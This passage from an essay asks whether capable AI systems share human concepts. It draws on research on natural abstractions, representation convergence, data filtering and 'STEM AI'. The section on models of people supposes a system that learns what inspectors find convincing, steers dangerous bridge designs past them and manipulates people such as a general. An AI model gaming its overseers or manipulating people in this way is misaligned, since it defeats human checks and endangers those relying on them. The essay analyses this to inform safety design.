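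The assumptions about the environment are also less realistic for people than for dishwashers. Richens and colleagues assume that the probabilities never change and that the agent can always return to any earlier situation. But a person who has already received nine polite requests may be tired of them and respond differently to a tenth, and if a person dies, the agent can't return to a situation in which they were alive. Researchers can partly deal with the first problem by treating the number of past requests as part of the situation. The second is harder because many of the worst things an agent could do to people are irreversible.

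Even where the theorems apply, they are about predicting what will follow an action. They don't guarantee that the agent knows what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose 70% of people accept a polite request and 40% accept a rude one. The agent makes a rude request and the person refuses. The two percentages are consistent with any probability from 50% to 100% that she would have accepted a polite one. People often rely on judgements about what would have happened when they decide who is to blame, so an agent could predict the result of every action correctly and still be unsure about something that matters to human morality.

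Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices contain the information, but not that the agent plans with it or could state it. The theorems are about predictive understanding and don't imply that the agent knows what it is like to be refused or insulted, or that it cares.

An agent can predict people's behavior accurately without having the same concepts as people. For example, suppose an agent offers strangers a share of 100 coins, and if a stranger rejects the offer, both get nothing. People often reject small shares. The agent could predict this from a table that lists how often people accept each offer. A person would explain it by saying that small offers are unfair, and would use the same idea to explain why people object to queue-jumping. The table gives the right answers about coins, but it wouldn't help someone tell the agent to be fair about something else.

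### Whether capable minds share concepts

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a reason to think the agent would develop concepts like ours. According to the hypothesis, most of the detail in any part of the world has no effect on anything far away, and the detail that does can usually be summarized briefly. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but an engineer can predict its effect on a piston from its temperature and pressure. Many kinds of minds would find the same summaries useful, and these would include many human concepts.

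If this is true of values, then pointing an AI at "fairness" might be fairly easy, because the AI would already have the concept. But accurate prediction alone doesn't guarantee that it would. In 2025, Wentworth and David Lorell considered two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables, and worked out when one agent's variables can be translated into the other's. Roughly, a variable can be translated if it accounts for everything that separate pieces of evidence have in common and an agent could still work it out with some of the evidence missing.

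A woman's generosity might pass this test. We could estimate it from her behaviour in either spring or autumn, and once we knew it, we might learn little more about her autumn behaviour from her spring behaviour. Fairness seems less likely to pass, because people who agree about queues disagree about taxes. An agent that had seen only queues might therefore form a different concept of fairness from one that had seen only taxes.

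In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea about neural networks, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They took matching pictures and captions and measured how many of an item's nearest neighbours, the items represented as most similar to it, were the same in a vision model and a language model. Better language models scored higher, but the score reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 when comparing ten neighbours each in a set of 1,000 items, so the models clearly had something in common. Most of the neighbours still differed, however, and Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 should count as strong agreement.

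In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues reported translating the numerical codes that one network gives to pieces of text into those of another, without any examples of the same text coded by both. This would be very hard if the two networks organised meanings in unrelated ways. But both had learned from human writing, so the similarity may come from the human concepts in that writing.

Better evidence would come from a system that learned without human examples. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess from the rules and from games against itself. Thomas McGrath and colleagues later found that they could read many human chess concepts, such as king safety, from activity inside its network. In 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues reported finding ideas in AlphaZero that go beyond ordinary human chess. Four grandmasters solved more of the relevant puzzles after studying examples.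 These results are encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis, since some of AlphaZero's concepts matched ours and people could learn at least some of the others, but AlphaZero was trained to win at chess, which is also the goal of human players.

Nayebi proves that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests and neither remembers more than the tests require, their memories must match, apart from the labels they use. Agents that face different tests may draw different distinctions. For example, a tax office and a charity both want to know who will pay, but the tax office needs to identify people who are afraid of fines, while the charity needs to identify people who feel sorry for strangers. If each kept only what it needed, neither could translate its records into the other's.

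An AI that wanted something very different from what people want might therefore share our concepts of wood and temperature, which matter for nearly every purpose, but have only a rough concept of fairness. Whether it needed a better one would depend on how much it dealt with people. In practice, agents remember far more than they need, so the sharp match in Nayebi's theorem is an idealisation.

### Capable systems with large gaps

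AlphaZero is also the simplest example of a very capable system with no knowledge of people. It played chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi better than any human, and never had to predict what anyone would feel or accept, because no position on the board depends on that.

This refutes the claim that high ability at any task requires understanding people. But it is weak evidence about a general agent, which would have to do many things that people could help or hinder. A better test would be a system that has broad abilities but lacks knowledge closely related to them.

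*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes an experiment of roughly this kind, in which Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological weapons out of the text on which they trained language models from scratch. The models did much worse on questions about the subject, but the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore, even with as many as 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) about biological threats. Restoring it took much less training in models that had learned the material and then had it suppressed.

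However, a model could still use the missing information if somebody put it in the prompt. The filtering had removed facts without removing the ability to understand them, so a model with a search engine might look up what it had never learned.

It would also be much harder to filter out information about human values than information about biological weapons. Few texts describe how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and a model can learn to write letters or solve equations without them. Almost every novel, complaint and newspaper article contains information about what people want. A filter that removed all of it would leave very little text to train on, and a model trained on the rest would probably be much less useful. The experiment shows that a broadly capable model can have a lasting gap in its knowledge, but that gap was in a subject that is easy to separate from everything else.

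### Building AI without models of people

Some researchers have suggested creating such a gap on purpose. *Thoughts on Human Models*, by Kumar and Garrabrant, gives reasons to be cautious about AI designs that rely on models of people, such as value learners and systems that imitate how people think, even when those designs are meant to make AI safe.

One of their reasons is that a system's work is harder to check if the system models people. Suppose that 10% of a system's bridge designs are dangerous, and an inspector approves all of the sound ones. If the system knows only about bridges, its mistakes aren't designed to get past her, and she might catch 90% of the dangerous designs. About 1% of the designs she approves would then be dangerous. If the system has learned what inspectors find convincing, it could aim directly for her approval. She might then catch only 20% of the dangerous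 designs, and about 8% of those she approves would be dangerous.

A system that knows little about people would also have to learn more before it could manipulate them. For example, it is hard to trick a general into launching missiles without some idea of what generals fear. Such a system might still hurt people by accident, but they would have a better chance of noticing and stopping it.

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described one version of the idea as "STEM AI", a system trained only on science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Such a system might design a better battery or prove a theorem without learning how to win an argument. It would be much less useful in medicine, law or government, where a good answer depends on what people want. Its users would have to state every relevant human need in technical terms and could easily leave one out, as the owner of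 the outcome pump did.

Human supervision also conflicts with keeping the system ignorant. If people watch how it reasons and train it to reason in ways they approve of, it will learn something about what they approve of. Designers who want to keep it ignorant would have to do without this training, although they could still inspect its reasoning without rewarding or correcting it.

Another objection is that the system might work out what its designers had left out. Scientific papers contain evidence of which diseases researchers study most and which experiments they consider too cruel to do. Engineering standards show how tall people are, how much noise they can stand and how much they will spend to avoid a death. Even a collection of chess games between people, without any commentary, shows that they make more mistakes when short of time.

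A 2024 experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues suggests that this worry is reasonable. They trained a language model on the distances between various cities and a place identified only by a code. No single example revealed the place, but the model combined the examples during training and could afterwards say that it was Paris and answer other questions about it. The researchers found that models did this unreliably, especially small models faced with complicated patterns. The model had also learned about Paris from other text, so it only had to recognise the city. An AI that had never read about grief would find it harder to infer what grief is from building regulations.

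A capable system would probably infer more about people if it had more to gain from doing so. A system that only designs batteries has little use for understanding human motives, and may never infer them from the clues it has. If the same system had to negotiate for lithium, it would do badly until it learned how suppliers respond, and each negotiation would give it more evidence. Designers who want a capable system to stay ignorant of people therefore have to restrict what it does as well as what it reads, and keep those restrictions in place after it becomes useful enough that people want its help with other things.
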